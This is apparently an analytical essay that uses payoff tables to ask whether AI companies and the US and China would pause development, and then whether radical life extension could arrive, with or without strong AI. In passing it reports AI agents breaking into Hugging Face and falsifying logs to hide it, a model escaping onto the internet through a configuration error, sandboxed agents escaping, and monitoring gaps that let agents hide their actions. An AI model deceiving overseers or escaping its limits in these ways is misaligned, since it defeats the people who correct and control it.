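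| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −2, −2 | 4, −8 |
| A stops | −8, 4 | 0, 0 |

If B races, A scores −2 by racing and −8 by stopping. If B stops, A scores 4 by racing and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score −2, although both would have preferred to stop together and score 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

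Now suppose both countries believe that any strong AI, whoever builds it, has a 50% chance of ruining them both, and that ruin scores −40. A country that builds alone then has an expected score of half of 4 plus half of −40, or −18.

| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −21, −21 | −18, −24 |
| A stops | −24, −18 | 0, 0 |

Each country's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, as it did for the two reluctant companies in the earlier model. A should stop unless it thinks the chance that B will race is above six in seven, so an agreement could hold despite considerable suspicion. If ruin were certain, neither country could gain by racing, whatever the other did.

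With these scores, the temptation to cheat disappears once both countries put the risk of ruin above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Below that, building alone scores more than 0. The threshold depends on the invented scores, and a bigger prize would raise it. But people who disagree about whether rivals would stop may be disagreeing about how much danger those rivals see.

### What companies held back in 2026

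In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that expects its rivals to race would choose such a policy in either table.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but the letter itself did not stop any training. During a safety exercise that month, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

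OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

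OpenAI's rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same month, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

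Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

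These decisions suggest that companies can sometimes pause despite competition. But the pauses were short compared with the leads companies hold over each other. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses for eleven days can expect to stay close to its rivals. None of the pauses tested whether a company would let a rival overtake it for good.

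Some of them slowed only sales, and a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to develop the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's proposals by saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Even so, a company that delays a release can lose some of its lead over rivals. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

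Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the November training run or will see the day it starts. The company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for a stock market listing. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the blogger believes something was delayed. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

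### An agreement to go slower

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies slow down together. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

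Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Both promises are easier to keep than a promise to stop, because a company that admits an evaluator can keep training its models.

Agreeing on a common pace is harder, partly because of the law. Competition law is meant to prevent rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that agreed to slow down could end up in court. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exceptions for cooperation on safety. Without such exceptions, two companies that wanted to stop might be unable to make a binding agreement.

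In November, Amodei (2026) instead called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as in Good's argument. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety work.

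Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks, while six waits under the proposed law would total a year to a year and a half, closer to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because developers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

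Other critics doubt that Amodei should have so much influence over the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it proposed the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers, and that nobody would restrain the regulator. Both objections concern who would benefit from a slowdown, and they give no reason to think that companies would refuse one that the law imposed on all of them.

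### What the two governments have agreed

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, not just AI far beyond human ability.) The companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, and it does not require anyone to stop training.

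Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). By November he was willing to accept some regulation, but not, he said, if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him saying "whoever wins SI wins", which is the belief behind the first payoff table.

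VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. An exchange in the talks was due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the plan in almost the same words, except that China called the subject "AI" and the White House called it "SI". The American announcement gave no date for opening the channel, and it was still unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας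 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out goals for the talks that included sharing good methods of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations.

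A country could keep to the military agreement and still build strong AI as fast as possible, because the agreement limits the use of AI, not its development. Bessent told an interviewer that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

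### How each side could check on the other

The payoff tables show how often inspectors would have to catch cheating to deter it. In the first table, a country that secretly races while the other stops scores 4. If inspectors catch it early enough for the other country to resume racing, both score −2. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below two in three. If both countries also saw a 5 per cent risk of ruin, inspectors would need to catch only about one cheat in three. Fear of the technology can therefore make up, at least partly, for weak inspections.

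An agreement between two states to stop large training runs would be much easier to check than a waiting period like Anthropic's. Inspectors could count chips at registered sites and monitor their power use, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. To check a waiting period, they would need to know what researchers were asking the new model to do and decide whether each task was safety work. Research into why a model deceives its users might count as safety work, even though the findings could also help developers build a more capable model.

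Inside one country, embedded evaluators might make such judgements. However, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to show everything to American evaluators, they would hardly show it to Chinese ones, and Chinese companies would have the same worry. Governments would also fear that an inspector might steal a model's weights.

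Evaluators can miss things or have to take a company's word. The organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Confirming a hostile state's fixes would be harder than confirming those of a friendly company.

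The incident channel is more modest, but it too needs arrangements that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an AI that accidentally shuts down a hospital with a cyberattack. Such a channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and give officials practice in exchanging information that both sides would rather keep secret, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

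Inspectors would also have to be quick. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped and inspectors took three months to discover that China had not, China could have closed a quarter to half of the gap. The United States would still be ahead when it resumed. But if the United States cheated for three months, China would fall further behind and have less chance of catching up. The country in second place therefore has more reason to demand fast inspections.

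### Whether China would race

People who think nobody can stop strong AI often say that if America doesn't build it, China will. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

There are good reasons to expect China to race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China believes this, it may see a joint stop as a way to keep it in second place. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's proposals encourage that reading, since he wants to keep the export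 controls while seeking China's cooperation. China has also ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence, which Bessent takes as a sign that it is building its own supply. China might also sign an agreement and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

The opposite argument is that the United States, as the leader, is more likely than China to refuse a joint stop. Suppose that in the first table the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and China 20 per cent. If both race, China scores 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 8, or −5.6, and the United States scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. A joint stop gives both countries 0, which is much better than racing for China but slightly worse for the United States. The United States would also prefer a joint stop if it put the risk of ruin above about 4 per cent.

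China would also have trouble racing alone. Bessent thinks its chip industry is "probably many years behind". An American pause might slow China, though nobody knows by how much, because its companies would have no newer American models to learn from. Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the state of the art much on its own, and he thinks the United States has other ways to restrain it.

Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is only weak evidence of what China would do, because a government can say this without giving anything up. Trump and Bessent, meanwhile, have said openly that they intend to win the AI race, and a Chinese adviser could quote them to argue that China has to race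 because America certainly will.

China might accept a joint stop even if it would race against a United States that stopped alone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would not, China is not his main reason for opposing a pause. He also opposes one because he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes people can build it safely. In the tables, someone with those beliefs would keep racing even if China stopped.

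In 2026, the United States invited China to talk about the risks of AI and report accidents, but it did not propose that both countries stop, so China's answer to such an offer is unknown.

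## Whether radical life extension is on its way, and who could stop it

No government has asked its rivals to stop research on ageing. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing whether people could live to 150 (The Week, 2026). Leaders of that age have little reason to ban the research. The larger doubts are whether it can succeed and whether enough people will pay for it.

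### How fast death rates would have to fall

From about the age of 40, a person's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825, and *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives the same doubling time for people today. Gompertz's formula for the death rate at age *t* is *αe*^(*βt*). For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* puts *α* at 0.000058 and *β* at 0.085, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.085, or 8.2 years. A man of 60 has about a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year, and a man of 80 about 5 per cent.

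If a treatment halved the death rate at every age, a man of 68 would face the risk that a man of 60 faces now, and men would live about eight years longer on average. A man who began the treatment at 70 would gain only about six years, because some of the benefit goes to men who would otherwise have died before 70.

Halving the death rate once adds those years once. On these figures, escape velocity would take a cut of about 8 per cent every year, enough to offset the 9 per cent rise from another year of age. (De Grey's 10 per cent was a round number.)

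Medicine has never come close to radical life extension. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The chance of dying between ages 55 and 74 fell by an average of 1.8 per cent a year for men and 1.5 per cent for women. In the 2010s it fell by only 1.2 and 0.7 per cent a year.

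Dividing the yearly fall in death rates by *β* gives the approximate gain in life expectancy per calendar year.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Gain in life expectancy per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1 month | Western European women aged 55–74 in the 2010s |
| 1.5% | 2 months | The same women over the whole period |
| 2.5% | 3.5 months | The demographers' "radical life extension" |
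| 8% | 1 year | Longevity escape velocity |

Death rates would therefore have to fall about five times as fast as they did in Western Europe over those 27 years, and keep falling at that speed.

If they did, small differences in age would matter a great deal. A man whose risk of death stayed for ever at the level of a 60-year-old's would live another 105 years on average, compared with 19 if it stayed at the level of an 80-year-old's. De Grey made the same point in 2004, when he guessed that if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

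### What the slowdown in life expectancy shows

In "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", published in *Nature Aging* in 2024, Olshansky and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions, which Scientific American reports the researchers attributed to both places having made their large gains only recently.

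The group also estimated that, on average, 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born in 2019 would live to 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8 and 4.4 per cent, while the American figures were 3.1 and 1.3 per cent. If life expectancy had instead kept rising by three years a decade, about 6 per cent of Japanese women would live to 150, whereas the longest life on record is 122 years.

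Curing diseases one at a time would not bring such lifespans much closer. Olshansky calculates that a cure for cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and a cure for heart disease about four and a half. Curing all fatal diseases would raise it only to about 90. Someone saved from a heart attack at 85 still faces the other causes of death at that age, and the risk from them keeps doubling as the person gets older.

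Further gains also become harder. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports the group's finding that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3 per cent cut. The simple formula above gives about 8 per cent for both, so it may make escape velocity look easier to reach than it is for people who already live long lives.

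Other demographers have found a slowdown by following generations instead of calendar years. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six forecasting methods for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. It forecasts that life expectancy in the leading countries will rise 37 to 52 per cent more slowly from one birth year to the next than it did for people born between 1900 and 1938, and that none of the generations studied will live to 100 on average.

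The slowdown in life expectancy gains is poor evidence that medicine has reached a limit in old age. In Switzerland, 54 per cent of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, and only 5 per cent from deaths after 60. Doctors have already prevented most of the childhood deaths that used to hold the average down, so few are left to prevent.

Bonnet and colleagues found no clear ceiling on life expectancy either. In the regions where it was highest, men were still gaining about two and a half months a year in the 2010s, and women about one and a half. Most of the slowdown was in regions that were already behind. But even in the leading regions, life expectancy would have to rise at least five times as fast to reach escape velocity.

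De Grey accepts Olshansky's data but objects to the paper's title, because the data don't show whether researchers will find a way to treat ageing itself. William Mair, a biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), points out that nobody tried to slow ageing in those populations between 1990 and 2019. Olshansky's own group wrote that the limits "are not brick walls". In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that somebody already alive would reach 150. Austad says the paper doesn't affect the bet, because both men always thought that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough in the biology of ageing.

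### De Grey's plan to repair the damage

Researchers have long tried to slow ageing by changing metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive. De Grey thinks metabolism is too complicated to redesign safely. He points out that metabolism causes damage throughout life, yet most people stay healthy until middle age, so the body must tolerate a certain amount of damage. If doctors removed enough every few decades to keep it below that level, they would not need to know exactly how it arose.

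De Grey lists seven kinds of damage and a repair for each. In 2006 he gave researchers an even chance of developing the first versions of these repairs within about 25 years if the early work was soon well funded. The last column of the table gives his own account of progress, from an interview with The Week.

| Damage | Proposed repair | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cells | Stem cells and growth factors | In human trials |
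| Worn-out cells that do not die | Treatments that kill them | In human trials |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Stopping cells from rebuilding the ends of their chromosomes | Some progress with a related approach |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Copies of 13 genes in the cell's nucleus | Still a major obstacle |
| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from microbes | Advancing, but some way from use in patients |
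| Waste between cells | Getting the immune system to remove it | In tests |
| Stiff links between proteins | Molecules that break the links | Still a major obstacle |

De Grey's list of seven kinds of damage may be incomplete. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* compares it with another well-known list, the Hallmarks of Aging, and treats both as open to debate. If an eighth kind of damage kills people at 110, repairing the other seven will not help them live much longer than that. De Grey can reply that patients would by then have had decades to wait for an eighth repair.

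The repairs could also interfere with one another. Cells rebuild the ends of their chromosomes with an enzyme called telomerase. Removing it from the whole body would keep tumours from growing indefinitely, but it would also limit the stem cells that renew the skin and blood, so patients would need regular stem cell transplants. De Grey's own foundation has since tested a gene therapy in mice that instead restores telomerase. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper co-written by a cancer biologist, questions for similar reasons whether anyone can greatly slow ageing without serious side effects.

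None of this makes the plan impossible in principle. *Hacking Aging* notes that no natural law requires the risk of death to rise exponentially, and that in some species it stays level for long periods or falls with age. But those species evolved that way, while doctors would have to produce the same result in people who are already middle-aged.

### What has worked in animals

In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon doubled the lifespan of tiny worms by changing one gene, and her team later made worms live up to six times as long as normal. Andrzej Bartke's genetically altered mouse lived 1,819 days, about twice as long as an ordinary laboratory mouse. These animals carried the changes from birth, so they are stronger evidence that ageing can be altered than that a treatment could help someone who is already 60.

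Drugs that work later in life have smaller effects. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, makes cells behave partly as if food were scarce. In 2009 an American government programme reported that mice given rapamycin from the age of 20 months lived longer. The age by which nine-tenths of them had died rose by 9 per cent in males and 14 per cent in females. In 2025 researchers at a Max Planck institute in Cologne combined rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug, and raised the median lifespan of mice by about 27 per cent in males and 35 per cent in females, more than either drug did alone.

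A 30 per cent increase would give a person who would have lived to 80 another 24 years. But de Grey warned in 2006 that the life gained by eating less, an effect rapamycin partly imitates, does not grow in proportion to lifespan. Across the species he had looked at, underfeeding added six months to a year, however long the animal normally lived. If he is right, a drug that gives a mouse nine more months might give a person the same nine months.

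De Grey expected more from repairing several kinds of damage at once. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, he describes his foundation's first large test, which used 1,000 mice aged 18 months, an age he compares to about 55 in people. The mice had about a year left to live, and the goal was to add another. The four treatments were rapamycin, the telomerase gene therapy, transplants of bone marrow stem cells and a drug that kills worn-out cells.

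The last mouse died in February 2025. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the result a "qualified win" because the combination raised average lifespan, with more mice surviving into old age, but did not greatly extend the lives of the longest-lived mice. Olshansky's group saw much the same pattern in people. Escape velocity would require the oldest people to live much longer too.

In 2004 de Grey wanted to treble the remaining life of middle-aged mice, and thought this likely within ten years if the work was well funded. LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* now sets a lower target of at least doubling it. De Grey never received the money he had asked for, so missing the deadline is weak evidence against his science. But one combination of treatments the foundation tested has now fallen well short of even the lower target.

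### What has worked in people

Researchers have no evidence yet that any drug slows ageing in people. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that we cannot predict from the record lifespan of 122 years what such drugs would do, because nobody has given them to large numbers of healthy people for long enough. This is a fair argument for running trials, but it gives no reason to expect them to succeed.

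Trials of rapamycin and similar drugs have so far been small or disappointing. In 2014 a relative of rapamycin improved older people's response to a flu vaccine by about 20 per cent. In 2019 a similar drug failed to reduce respiratory illness in a large trial. In the PEARL trial, 114 people took weekly rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, which was the main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. The trial was too short to show whether rapamycin extends life.

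Many investors are more excited about reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes could turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A cell that reverts completely is no longer a skin or liver cell, and it may form a tumour. Researchers therefore try to switch on some of the genes for a short time, so that the cell becomes younger but remains the same type.

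*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* lists reprogramming among the methods that have extended the remaining life of old animals. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, researchers used three of Yamanaka's genes in 124-week-old mice. The treated mice lived another 18.5 weeks and the untreated ones about 9, so the treatment more than doubled the remaining life of the mice that received it. Over the whole lifespan, the gain was about 7 per cent.

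In January 2026 the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, to begin the first human trial. Its treatment, ER-100, delivers the three genes into the eyes of people with damaged optic nerves, and an antibiotic switches the genes on. Contrary Research's *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (2026), from the research arm of an investment firm, reports that as of June nobody had verifiably tested rejuvenation in people, and that the trial's results were still to come. Good results would be important for patients who are losing their sight, and would show that doctors can use the method in a human organ. They would not show that the method is safe in a heart or a brain, let alone a whole body.

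### Who pays for the research

*Natural Death*, an undated essay on the website Edge, complained that neither governments nor industry would pay for longevity research, and expressed hope for "an eccentric, farsighted billionaire". Several billionaires have since funded it. Altos Labs, which works on reprogramming, started in 2022 with $3 billion from backers including Jeff Bezos and Yuri Milner. Sam Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to human life. NewLimit, co-founded by Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raised $130 million in 2025 to look for other genes that make cells younger. Google's founders backed Calico, whose ageing research Kenyon now leads.

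Governments also fund a lot of relevant work. The US National Institute on Aging spends about $4.5 billion a year, although more than half goes to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. India began a national ageing programme in 2024, and a 2025 industry report describes a shift in China from treating single diseases towards intervening in ageing itself. These funders have different aims, and no single government could close all the laboratories.

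But many of the private companies each depend on one person's fortune, and they are pursuing the same idea, partial reprogramming. If it turns out to cause too many tumours, Altos, NewLimit and Life Biosciences will all suffer, like the hundred laboratories in the earlier model that shared one mistaken theory.

Funding does not always go to the experiments that would settle the most. Altos began with $3 billion, enough to fund de Grey's mouse programme for thirty years at his estimate of $100 million a year, while LEV Foundation planned its second mouse study "subject to funding". De Grey accuses Calico of wasting billions on basic biology because its backers would not listen to experts like him. Calico's researchers could answer that nobody can repair a process before understanding it. The results so far do not show who is right.

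### Regulators and long trials

Regulators in the United States and Europe do not approve drugs for ageing itself because they do not class it as a disease. Thomas Ramge, author of the 2025 book *The End of Ageing*, thinks this leaves large drug companies with no direct reason to develop such drugs. Doctors have not settled whether slowing ageing is a legitimate part of health care, a question discussed in an article in the December 2025 issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, titled *Aging Is Bad for You?*

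The geneticist Nir Barzilai designed the TAME trial partly to change this. He wants to give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and see whether it delays several diseases of old age at once. If it did, the FDA would have a model for approving other drugs that act on ageing. He discussed the plan with the agency in 2015. Nobody banned the trial, but ten years later he still had not raised the estimated $30–50 million needed to run it, less than 2 per cent of what Altos started with. The patent on metformin expired long ago, so no company would earn much from a good result.

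Researchers could recognise a breakthrough in life extension within a few years. Ramge believes it would take at least 50 years to prove that a therapy worked, even if it lengthened life by half, but this is too pessimistic for a treatment that works well. Suppose 1,500 men of 70 take a drug and another 1,500 take a placebo. By the American death rates above, about 240 of the placebo group would die within six years. If the drug halved the death rate, only about 125 of the treated men would die, a difference far too large to be luck. If it cut the death rate by a tenth, about 218 would die, and chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers would therefore need much larger or longer trials to find the small improvements that might add up to a breakthrough.

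Companies can also avoid the regulatory problem by targeting a specific disease, as Life Biosciences did. Once a drug is on sale, American doctors can prescribe it for other purposes, and some already prescribe rapamycin to healthy people. In 2025 the FDA's veterinary branch accepted early evidence that a pill from the company Loyal could lengthen the lives of older dogs, so regulators do not object in principle to the goal of longer life.

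Patients can go elsewhere too, so a regulator in one country cannot stop everyone from trying a treatment. Próspera, a business zone in Honduras with its own rules, has let a company sell an experimental gene therapy to visitors. A 2025 law in Montana allows licensed clinics to offer drugs that have passed only the first stage of safety testing. But clinics that sell to anyone who can pay seldom compare their customers with an untreated group, so researchers learn little from them. De Grey's argument depends on each generation of therapies improving on the last, which is hard if nobody knows which ones worked.

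### Moral opposition

Some philosophers hope that people will decide against much longer lives. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, regards mortality as a blessing. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes his plea to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". Francis Fukuyama, another member of the council, feared that a longer life might be good for each person but bad for society, because old people would hold on to power and slow the arrival of new ideas.

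Two scientists on the council, Elizabeth Blackburn and Janet Rowley, protested in *Reason as Our Guide* (2004) that the council's report wrongly treated research on ageing as a search for immortality. De Grey supports radical life extension and Kass opposes it, but de Grey sided with Kass on this point. When the biologist David Sinclair assured Kass in a radio debate that medicine could extend human lifespan by only about 30 per cent, Kass answered that modest success tends to lead to more ambitious attempts, and de Grey agreed.

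*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) argues more cautiously that nobody can know whether life without ageing would be better, since nobody has lived it, and so a great effort to achieve it is not rational. However, researchers do not have to decide this now. A person of 70 who takes a drug to avoid dementia can decide at 90 whether to continue. De Grey compares societies that might refuse such treatments to the Amish, who reject much modern technology, and thinks each society should choose after seeing how the treatments work in practice.

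The critics have had little effect on the research. In 2001, when Bush created the council, he also limited federal money for work on embryonic stem cells, which researchers hoped to use to replace worn-out tissue. The restriction delayed that work, but California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and Yamanaka's discovery then gave laboratories a way to make similar cells without embryos.

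A ban on ageing research itself would be harder to write because the research overlaps with other medicine. Rapamycin also protects transplanted kidneys, and the drugs that kill worn-out cells came partly from cancer research. Even Olshansky, the best-known sceptic of radical life extension, would oppose a ban. He wants governments to spend more on slowing ageing because he expects it to keep people healthy for longer, and he cites an estimate that one extra year of healthy life would be worth $38 trillion.

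### Wood's case for a choice

In *Choose radical healthy longevity for all*, the futurist David Wood (2025) supports radical life extension but rejects the idea that it will arrive by itself. He sees "nothing inevitable about the timing, the cost, the quality, or the availability". His doubts are about politics and markets, since he thinks the science is promising. He wants more public funding for the research because private backers may choose projects that suit themselves.

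People who expect cheap treatments for everyone often point to computers and televisions, which fell in price as companies competed. Wood replies that medical prices often don't follow this pattern. After inflation, the American price of the newest cancer pills rose sixfold over 14 years, and the price of insulin tripled over 11. A government could decide that early treatment is cheaper than caring for frail people later, but Wood doubts that every government would act on this.

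Wealth already affects lifespan more than a cure for cancer would. In the United States in 2014, men in the richest 1 per cent lived almost 15 years longer than men in the poorest 1 per cent, and the gap for women was 10 years. If a new treatment let 1 per cent of people live to 150 instead of 80, the average lifespan would rise by only about eight months.

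## Whether strong AI would bring radical life extension with it

No treatment has yet slowed ageing in people, and Dario Amodei expects AI to change that. If strong AI is the only realistic route to much longer lives, governments that stopped it would also delay life extension. Otherwise, they could stop strong AI and let research on ageing continue.

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By "powerful AI" he meant a system at the upper end of strong AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body, but it could order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to do.

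He began by asking how much extra intelligence helps. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and researchers who lack data may gain little from more thinking. He named five things that can hold research back however clever the researchers are: slow cells and machines, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and ethical rules, and the limits of physics.

Even so, Amodei thinks a lack of intelligence limits biology where it matters most. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many could have come years earlier, and most do not depend on one another, so a million AI biologists could work on them at the same time. He guesses they would make such discoveries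 at least ten times as fast. He strongly doubts that they could make a hundred years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei's example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He says people knew for 25 years that bacteria used it before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. The example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay came from missing data, one of his own five limits. Biologists noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 but did not link them to viruses until 2005, when public databases held enough viral DNA for someone to spot the match. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the repeats belong to an immune system, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Researchers who make one great discovery also attract money and gifted students, which help them make the next.

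Amodei expects the compressed century to double the human lifespan to 150. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, that some turtles live for 200 years, and that drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. He grants that the twentieth-century gain came mostly from fewer children dying, and that escape velocity may be biologically impossible.

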